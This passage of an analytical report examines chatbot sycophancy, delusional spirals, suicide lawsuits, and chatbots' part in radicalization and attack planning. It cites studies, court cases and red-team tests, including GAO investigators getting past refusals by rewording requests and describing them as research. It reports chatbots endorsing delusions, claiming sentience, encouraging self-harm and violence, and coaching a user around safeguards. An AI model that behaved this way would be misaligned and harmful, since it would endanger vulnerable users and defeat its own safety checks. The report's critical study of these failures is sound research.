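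Whether a chatbot drafts the replies or runs the conversation itself may matter less to the victim than to the scammer. If a worker pastes the victim's messages into ChatGPT and sends back whatever it suggests, the victim is already reading the model's words. But the worker's time still limits how many people the operation can court, and full automation would largely remove that limit.

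## How replies can deepen self-harm and delusion

When a chatbot deepens someone's delusion or despair, there is often no third party who wants something from him, as there is in a scam. A distressed person tells an ordinary chatbot what he believes or fears and gets a friendly answer. He may value the conversation highly even while it makes him worse.

### How agreement builds on itself

Imagine a man who has slept badly for a week and has begun to think his neighbor's porch light is flashing messages at him. He mentions it to a chatbot, which praises his eye for detail and asks what patterns he has noticed. That night he writes down the time of every flash. The next day he returns with two pages of times and a theory about who is sending the messages. The chatbot helps him arrange the times in a table, which gives him a document that looks like evidence.

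In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues (2026) call this process bidirectional belief amplification (*folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share). On their account, the chatbot's habits and the user's biases reinforce each other. The belief hardens, and the user grows more attached to the chatbot and sees less of other people, including friends and relatives who might have offered an ordinary explanation, such as a loose bulb in the porch light.

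The chatbot's part in this usually begins with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests. Agreement can then become self-sustaining, because a model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. By the tenth turn, the man's chatbot has already agreed with him nine times, and a reply that called the theory mistaken would contradict those earlier replies.

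Similar loops could develop without any delusion. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask whether the stove is really off, feel relief at a reassuring answer, and soon need to ask again. A depressed person who keeps canceling plans may hear that rest is important. Most people would find either reply kind and harmless.

The media often call the delusional cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognized diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause it. People who are becoming psychotic often incorporate the technology around them into their delusions. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed a machine was influencing them, and radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing any. Evidence against chatbots therefore has to show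 that their replies changed the course of the illness, not just that the patient talked to one.

### Sycophancy, memory and long conversations

If the loop works as described, models should become more agreeable as they learn more about a user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 American college students, who used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks and asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without a student's chat history, and had another model judge whether the answers were too agreeable.

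In three of the models, sycophancy increased most with a memory profile, a summary of the user like those that commercial chatbots keep. The increase was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation history raised sycophancy instead, by 25%. Neither kind of context significantly changed sycophancy in GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, so the problem seems avoidable.

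Conversation length alone had some effect on sycophancy, which rose 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini after an artificial conversation involving no student. But for three models, a profile summarizing the user's conversation history had more effect than the history itself. Information about the user may therefore matter more than the length of the conversation.

The students were mostly not in crisis, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model received the original transcript up to and including one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked that reply for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion. Every model received the same user messages, so no model could do worse because its user had pushed harder.

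The researchers then added more of the original conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, they adjusted for how often the original chatbot had behaved the same way. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or companionable replies by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or active help with harm.

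These results only partly fit the loop. The models endorsed more delusions and intervened less as the history grew, but they did not flatter users more. The added messages also came from the same troubled conversations, so the models received more delusional material as well as more text. An extra 350 messages on an unrelated subject might have had no such effect.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged the same weakness in ChatGPT, writing in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, 2025). The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. A company has little reason to invent such a flaw, so this is good evidence that the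 problem existed, though we can't tell from the passage how common it was.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to detect risk that builds over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 39% improvement in safe responses on suicide and self-harm for GPT-5.5 Instant. Tailoring replies to the user's state may also help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that escalation weakened substantially when the chatbot's replies accounted for a running score of how delusional the user's language had become.

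### 810 conversations with simulated patients

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots become less safe over a conversation. Their system, SIM-VAIL, simulates users with language models instructed to play a person. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", their term for a conversation in which supportive replies worsen the problem that makes the user vulnerable.

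Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). Each also had one of six intents:

- having a belief confirmed
- getting permission or help for a risky action
- getting reassurance that allows them to avoid something
- relying on the chatbot emotionally
- playing down their symptoms
- glorifying their suffering or extreme state

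Combining these gave 30 profiles. A simulated user with each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed or that the exchange was complete. The median length was eight turns. Other models scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental health risk, including how concerning the chatbot's behavior was overall.

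Chatbots behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Requests for reassurance led to relatively low harm scores, while glorification, emotional reliance and risky plans led to high ones. The combination of condition and request also mattered. For example, users with OCD generally got safe replies, but not when they relied on the chatbot emotionally or asked for help with a risky plan.

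As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents. The chatbots' behavior toward them was significantly less concerning, so the requests alone do not explain the high scores.

The chatbots' scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Because Claude models had also played the users and the judges, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the original test.

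Risk scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations by trajectory, meaning how risk changed from turn to turn, and found four types. In low-risk conversations, the scores hardly changed. In gradual escalation, they climbed over many turns, and in early escalation, they jumped soon after the first turn and stayed high. In recovery, they rose and then fell.

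These types overlap a good deal. The researchers decided on four groups using a measure of how well separated they are, on which 1 is a perfect score. Four groups scored 0.32 and three scored 0.31, so the types are better treated as convenient descriptions than as distinct kinds of conversation.

### Replacing a single reply

The researchers also tried changing the course of a conversation. In each of 518 suitable conversations, they located the first reply that scored 7 or more. They then continued the conversation from that point in two versions, one with the original reply and one with a safer reply written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

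The safer reply led to less concerning behavior afterward. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the researchers' answers, the chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in the unchanged version. Four turns later the gap was 0.42 points, but the decrease could be due to chance.

One reply can therefore affect several later ones, as expected from the loop. But a difference of about half a point is small on a ten-point scale, given that the replaced replies had scored at least 7. The conversations seem to have mostly returned to the course they were already on.

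Rewriting the user's preceding message to be calmer had a much more consistent effect on the chatbot's reply. Chatbots evidently followed the user's lead closely, which is bad for a user who is escalating but also means a small change of direction by the user can make the conversation safer.

### A pushy user and an early stop

A loop requires influence in both directions. SIM-VAIL shows that chatbots respond to users, but it provides much weaker evidence that users respond to chatbots, because its simulated users had instructions to keep pushing toward a safety failure whatever the chatbot replied. When a referee asked for evidence of this second influence, the researchers measured how forcefully the simulated users escalated after a safer reply. The score fell by only 0.12 points, and the researchers agreed that a conclusive test would need more realistic simulated users.

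The user's persistence also makes the rising scores ambiguous. A chatbot may do worse on turn eight than on turn two because the longer history has weakened its safeguards, or because the user is pressing harder by then. *DelusionEval* separates these explanations better because the researchers kept the user's messages the same while changing the length of the history.

Stopping early creates another problem, because the researchers filled in the missing turns with the last observed score to compare conversations of different lengths. If a chatbot failed on turn four with a score of 8, the conversation also counted as an 8 on turns five to ten. The main test of the rise seems to have included these filled-in scores, since its reported degrees of freedom (7,289) exceed the number of real turns (6,329).

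Filling in scores can produce a rising curve from a chatbot that never changes. Suppose that on every turn a chatbot has a 10% chance of giving a reply that scores 8 and otherwise scores 1, and that the conversation stops at the first failure. With the missing turns filled in, the average score on turn *t* is:

average = 1 + 7 × (1 − 0.9^*t*)

This gives 1.7 on the first turn, 3.9 on the fifth and 5.6 on the tenth. The value more than triples even though the chatbot is as safe on the last turn as on the first.

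To check whether early stopping explained the rise, the researchers continued 766 of the conversations that had stopped early until each reached ten turns. Scores on the added turns stayed close to the last original score, whereas most would drop back to 1 in the invented example. The average conversation score rose by 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same type of trajectory. Chatbots that had failed usually kept behaving badly, so early stopping probably does not explain the rise. However, the added turns had the same pushy user, and ten turns is far fewer than the thousands of messages in some real cases.

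The scores are also uncertain. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 of the exchanges, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated ones. Two doctors rating the same exchange agreed even less, with a correlation of 0.41. The automated judge was therefore about as reliable as a single doctor, but doctors were not very reliable at this task. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed more closely with the automated scores for whole conversations (0.73), though he had helped design the study.

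This much disagreement is unlikely to erase large differences, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but it could erase small ones. The turn-by-turn scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 need extra caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced them. In a separate check, models rated their own conversations 0.9 points less concerning than other models did.

None of these scores measures how often chatbots harm people. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against using SIM-VAIL to estimate how common concerning conversations are in ordinary use, because it deliberately puts chatbots under pressure.

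In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran them with four models. An automated judge decided that 37% of the replies would make matters worse and 53% would improve them. But the simulated users followed a scripted decline through the stages of an illness, and the judge saw each reply without the earlier conversation. The study can therefore show which replies look harmful at each stage, but not whether one harmful reply leads to another.

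### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Studying real conversations avoids the problems of simulated users but introduces selection bias. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and most of the conversations whose model could be identified were with GPT-4o.

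The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. About half had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light.

Two researchers read every message that the model labeled as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 messages about violence toward others, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 33.3% and 17%, so neither figure is safe to rely on.

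Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The researchers suggest that such messages may keep people talking. Another possible explanation is that people who were already deeply involved talked longer and said more romantic things.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 such users to test the loop itself. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages that came before it. Each earlier message adds some influence, which then fades:

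influence after *n* turns = *β* × e^(−*λn*)

Here *β* is the initial strength of the influence and *λ* is the rate at which it fades, so it halves every 0.69/*λ* turns. The influences of delusional messages that come close together add up. The table shows the estimates for the four possible paths, and its last column converts the average accumulated influence into a change in the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

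| Path | Initial strength (*β*) | Turns until influence halves | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message strongly influenced the chatbot, but the effect almost disappeared within a few turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs.

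If a chatbot's own earlier replies sustain a user's delusion, it needs to be able to reverse course as well as avoid echoing the user. Mehta and colleagues argue that safety tests should measure this ability directly. In SIM-VAIL, replacing one reply had a small effect, which suggests that a single correction may not be enough.

The evidence that chatbots influenced users is weaker. Including this influence in the model improved its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 1%. The improvement was statistically significant, but with about 390,000 messages even a slight one would be. The method also tests only whether one kind of message helps predict another. If a man stops sleeping and becomes more delusional by the hour, the chatbot's agreement may come before his next delusional message without causing it. Part of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may also just reflect conversations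 staying on one subject.

All of the users in these studies had already come to harm. In the study of delusional spirals, the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can't be used to estimate how many people have similar conversations and remain well. The logs also provide no comparison with static text. Measuring how much interactivity multiplies the risk would require randomly assigning vulnerable people to a validating chatbot or an equally validating text, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve that.

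### Heavy use, loneliness and base rates

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 ordinary users, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day were lonelier, spent less time with others and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

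That result is a correlation, even though the trial was randomized. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond a short daily minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The assigned conditions had smaller and more mixed effects. For example, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

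Distressed people also have good reasons to seek out chatbots, which are free, always available and less embarrassing to confide in than a person. In one survey cited in the study of delusional spirals, 24% of American adults had used a chatbot for mental health. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

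Some chatbot users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, and many would leave behind recent conversations with a chatbot. We would therefore expect to find tragic transcripts even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, or prevented some deaths. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare death rates among similar people who did and did not use chatbots, or who used safer and less safe versions.

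With so many users, even a small effect could be very serious. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, the example above would include about 720 more deaths a year, and they would be hard to find in transcripts or national statistics.

Some users credit chatbots with helping them. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey covered only students who had chosen to use the app and could not include anyone who had died, so this evidence is as one-sided as the chat logs.

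A randomized trial offers stronger evidence of benefit. Moore and colleagues note that American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list. That chatbot was built for treatment, though, and the trial didn't compare it with static material such as a self-help book.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families and state governments have filed lawsuits that raise these questions. Their complaints contain details that researchers rarely see, but the plaintiffs chose which parts of the private conversations to include.

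In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide. The companies denied responsibility, and Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. At an early stage, a federal judge declined to accept that argument and let most of the case continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. By then, Character.AI had announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18.

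Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation and gave him harmful help. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, the company argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its rules and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

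Both counts could be accurate. A reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the total of 1,275 does not show how many replies were harmful. But 100 suggestions to seek help would not excuse harmful replies between them. OpenAI's statement about long conversations, published the same day as the lawsuit, describes a chatbot that could both suggest help and give harmful replies.

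In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations including delusions, dependency and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that, among other harms, ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

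The states' central claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its product, and they may be able to win on that claim without showing that the chatbot helped cause a death. A family that sues over a death generally has to show this, and the chat logs cannot settle the question.

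## What the known cases show about radicalization and attack planning

When a chatbot user attacks other people, investigators face the same difficulty as in the suicide lawsuits. They may find months of violent conversation on the attacker's phone and still not know whether the chatbot gave him the idea, encouraged one he already had, or only helped him prepare.

### Beliefs, encouragement and preparation

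Suppose a man blames a mining company for his father's illness and talks to a chatbot about it every night. If after a few weeks he believes for the first time that the managers deserve to die, the chatbot has changed his beliefs. If he had already decided to kill a manager and the chatbot called him brave, it would have encouraged an existing intention. If it drew up a plan for him, it would have helped with preparation. A long conversation can include all three.

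Each role needs a different baseline. For changing beliefs, the baseline is a manifesto or a video, so the nearest evidence comes from the trials that compared political chats with written messages. For preparation, it is a search engine, as in the weapons studies. Encouragement has no obvious static baseline. A manifesto can praise attackers in general, but when a particular reader hesitates, it can't tell him he is ready. Before chatbots, someone who wanted that reassurance had to find another person willing to give it.

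Most documented cases concern encouragement or preparation. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism and technology, lists attacks and plots in which extremists consulted AI while planning, including a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes two more. A 16-year-old in Finland allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at his school, and a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives and tactics. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that a chatbot supplied the motive.

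The strongest allegation that a chatbot changed someone's beliefs comes from a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026) summarizes his family's claims. He began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for travel plans and help with writing. After he switched to its voice mode, it told him it was sentient and loved him, and convinced him that federal agents were watching him. In September it allegedly sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck came, and he later died by suicide. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play.

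If the family's complaint is accurate, the chatbot created the belief, encouraged him to act on it and chose the target. But the complaint is one side's account. His beliefs also resembled the delusions described in the previous section more than a political ideology, so his case would not count as radicalization under a definition that requires ideology.

Sorting cases by role could also hide a slower influence on beliefs. In July 2026 GNET argued that a chatbot can be an environment that shapes grievance and intent, even when no extremist is directing it. Its article draws on many of the same attacks, including those in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Finland. Detectives look for evidence of planning because they need it for a prosecution, and they have less reason to study the months of complaints that came before. Case files may therefore miss any influence a chatbot had on those complaints,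 but this gap is not evidence that the complaints would have developed differently without one.

### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

The most systematic look at attack planning is *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, which the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague published in October 2026. It analyzes twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. ICCT had identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025.

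ICCT looked for terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI had an operational use. It excluded the many militants and sympathizers who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. Someone whom a chatbot radicalized, but who then planned his attack without one, would also be excluded. The set is therefore good for studying preparation, but it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots radicalize people. It also can't be used to estimate what share of all plots involve AI, because it contains only those that do.

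The evidence in some cases is still thin. Police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", which could mean anything from asking a few questions to developing a detailed plan.

Organized groups seem to use chatbots for preparation too. ICCT describes research at Cambridge University in which Boko Haram militants said that chatbots had helped them improve their explosives and tactics, and that jihadist groups train their regional branches to use AI. The militants had already joined an armed group, so their interviews are evidence about preparation rather than radicalization. They may have exaggerated how much the chatbots helped. Some attempts fail, however. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions users in Yemen who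 tried to build missiles with one company's model and did not succeed.

Counts vary widely with the definition. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tracks more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) links these cases to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The tracker is longer than ICCT's list because it includes mass violence without a terrorist motive and is not limited to two continents. The death toll covers everyone who died in the attacks, including people who would have died even if the attacker had used a search engine instead of AI.

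### Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

Chail wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. Earlier in 2021 he had applied for military and police jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He did not join Replika, an app in which users create an artificial companion, until the start of December. He called his companion Sarai and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, many of them sexual.

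Jonathan Hall, who reviews the United Kingdom's terrorism laws, later described part of the conversation. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and Sarai replied "That's very wise" and said it knew he was well trained. The court also heard that Sarai still said it loved him after he called himself an assassin. Chail came to think that Sarai was an angel and that he would join it after death.

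GNET called Chail's case the only confirmed one in which a chatbot helped someone radicalize himself toward political violence. The order of events suggests that the chatbot encouraged him rather than changed his beliefs, because his grievance and his first attempts to get close to the royal family came before he used the app. The judge concluded that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and had acted on them, before he became psychotic. Hall's warning also concerns people "already disposed towards nihilism" who have nobody to contradict them.

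Chail could have learned about the massacre, the castle and crossbows from a search engine, but his chatbot companion also sent him messages admiring him and promising to love him. His is the clearest case for an effect specific to conversation, although he might have gone to Windsor anyway. The companion was a much cruder program than today's chatbots, so it did not need much intelligence to encourage him. There is no public evidence that Luka, the company behind Replika, noticed the messages before his arrest.

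### Months of ChatGPT before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a local school, injured 27 other people and killed herself. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged her account months earlier for graphic descriptions of violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The company banned the account, but she opened another.

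Police had already gone to the home several times because of concerns about her mental health, and had once taken guns from it, which they later returned to their owner. Her difficulties therefore did not begin with the chats, though we cannot infer from this when she first thought of an attack.

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the journalist Mark Follman, who wrote about them for *Mother Jones* in September. The Tyee later published his account as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). He quotes ChatGPT telling her, "You can still be twisted," as long as she was clever about it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports his finding that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*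 (Joveski, 2026) summarizes a November media report alleging that it also advised her on assembling and using weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies.

If these accounts are accurate, ChatGPT encouraged her and helped her prepare. But The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying'* (2026) points out that the *Mother Jones* article does not disclose its sources, so outsiders can't check what the journalist left out, such as how often the chatbot refused or suggested she seek help. The published excerpts also don't show whether the conversations deepened her interest in killing or only gave her somewhere to express it.

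She could probably have found some of the technical information with a search engine, because people discuss printed weapon parts openly online. But a search engine would not have joined in her fantasies for months or coached her on rewording a request, which helps only someone trying to get more out of a chatbot.

The conversations also gave OpenAI a warning that a book's publisher would never have had. Banning the account wasted most of that warning's value, because she could open a new account and the company no longer had a reason to watch her. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends interventions beyond refusing a request or closing an account. Reporting users to the police has drawbacks too, since many people write violent things and never hurt anyone. By late September, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from affected families and another from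 British Columbia. A central question in the lawsuits is whether a report to the police would have prevented this attack.

### Questions before the Florida State shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there. Investigators said he used a handgun belonging to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, so he did not need a chatbot to obtain a weapon. Other students remembered him expressing extreme political views well before the attack.

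Chat records made public in 2026 include questions about weapons, the attention that shootings receive and when part of the campus was busy. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over its chatbot's answers. Authorities believe gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan their attacks, according to ABC News.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged violence. It also said that after the shooting it had found an account that appeared to belong to the suspect and had given information to the police.

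In this report's terms, OpenAI was arguing that the multiplier for preparation was about 1. That is plausible for single facts, such as a building's busy hours, but less convincing for the conversation as a whole. Although a student could ask almost any of these questions innocently, a person who heard several together might have become alarmed and stopped answering. ChatGPT kept answering, as a search engine would have, so this failure makes it worse than a human adviser but not necessarily worse than the web.

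The Florida records contain much less evidence that the chatbot encouraged the user than the records from the other two cases do, and they give little reason to think it changed his beliefs. But the amount of public evidence varies widely across the three cases, and a prosecutor's selection of messages may leave out conversations that would show encouragement or a change in belief.

### Twelve hours with four chatbots

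Investigators can avoid some of these problems by posing as attackers. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced information that GAO judged feasible. Investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but did not build a device.

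Conversing with the chatbots, rather than sending single prompts, seems to have mattered. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators started with prewritten prompts, partly drawn from academic studies, and that every chatbot refused them. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on the replies. GAO confirms that its prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions, and that common techniques were enough to get past them.

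Each refusal gave the investigators a hint about what to change in their next request. The test shows that a determined user can get help that a chatbot at first refused to give. It does not show that the chatbots' memory of earlier turns made them more willing to help, because a user could make some of the same changes by opening a new chat for each attempt.

OpenAI's response to GAO shows how different a conversation can look when someone grades it one reply at a time. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. The company was judging its own product. Either those three replies contained most of what the investigators needed, or the investigators pieced their plan together from replies that OpenAI considers acceptable.

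GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots helped by assembling it into a workable plan in hours rather than weeks or months. That comparison is an estimate, because GAO did not have a second team attempt the same task with a search engine. GAO also tested each chatbot only once. The companies say they have since improved their safeguards.

### Twenty-seven models and one prompt at a time

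For a benchmark published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism sent nearly 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models and scored a single reply to each, rather than a multi-turn conversation. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses (32%, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave what the organization considered usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

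Two of the 27 models were open models with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all their answers were usable, and each model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 gave usable help about 27% of the time. That rate is still high, but it rests on graders' opinions rather than an uplift trial.

Describing an identical request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. This suggests why persistence can work, since a user who is refused can try another description. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a "conservative floor", partly because it asked each question only once. GAO's experience supports this, but the two tests used different tasks and standards, so a ratio of their results would be meaningless.

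A larger test followed in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Such a strict standard is reasonable when one answer could be dangerous, but the failure rate does not show how often a typical model helps.

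Neither organization tested whether a chatbot can turn a peaceful person into a violent one. Their testers pretended to already have a goal, and the tests measured only how much help they got.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best experiments on extreme beliefs point to a benefit. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, answering each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A comparison group chatted with the model about an unrelated subject.

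This is an impressive result for beliefs that many psychologists thought facts could rarely change. The researchers' explanation is that believers' reasons vary too much for any general rebuttal to answer them all. That suggests interactivity matters, but the experiment did not test this, because no participants read a written rebuttal. The ideal baseline would have been a page that answered each person's stated reasons, with no further exchange.

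The same abilities can make a model effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk to GPT-4o about a theory they were unsure about. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version produced similar results, so its safeguards did little to prevent the effect. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less able to promote a conspiracy, which fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, or claims that look like facts.

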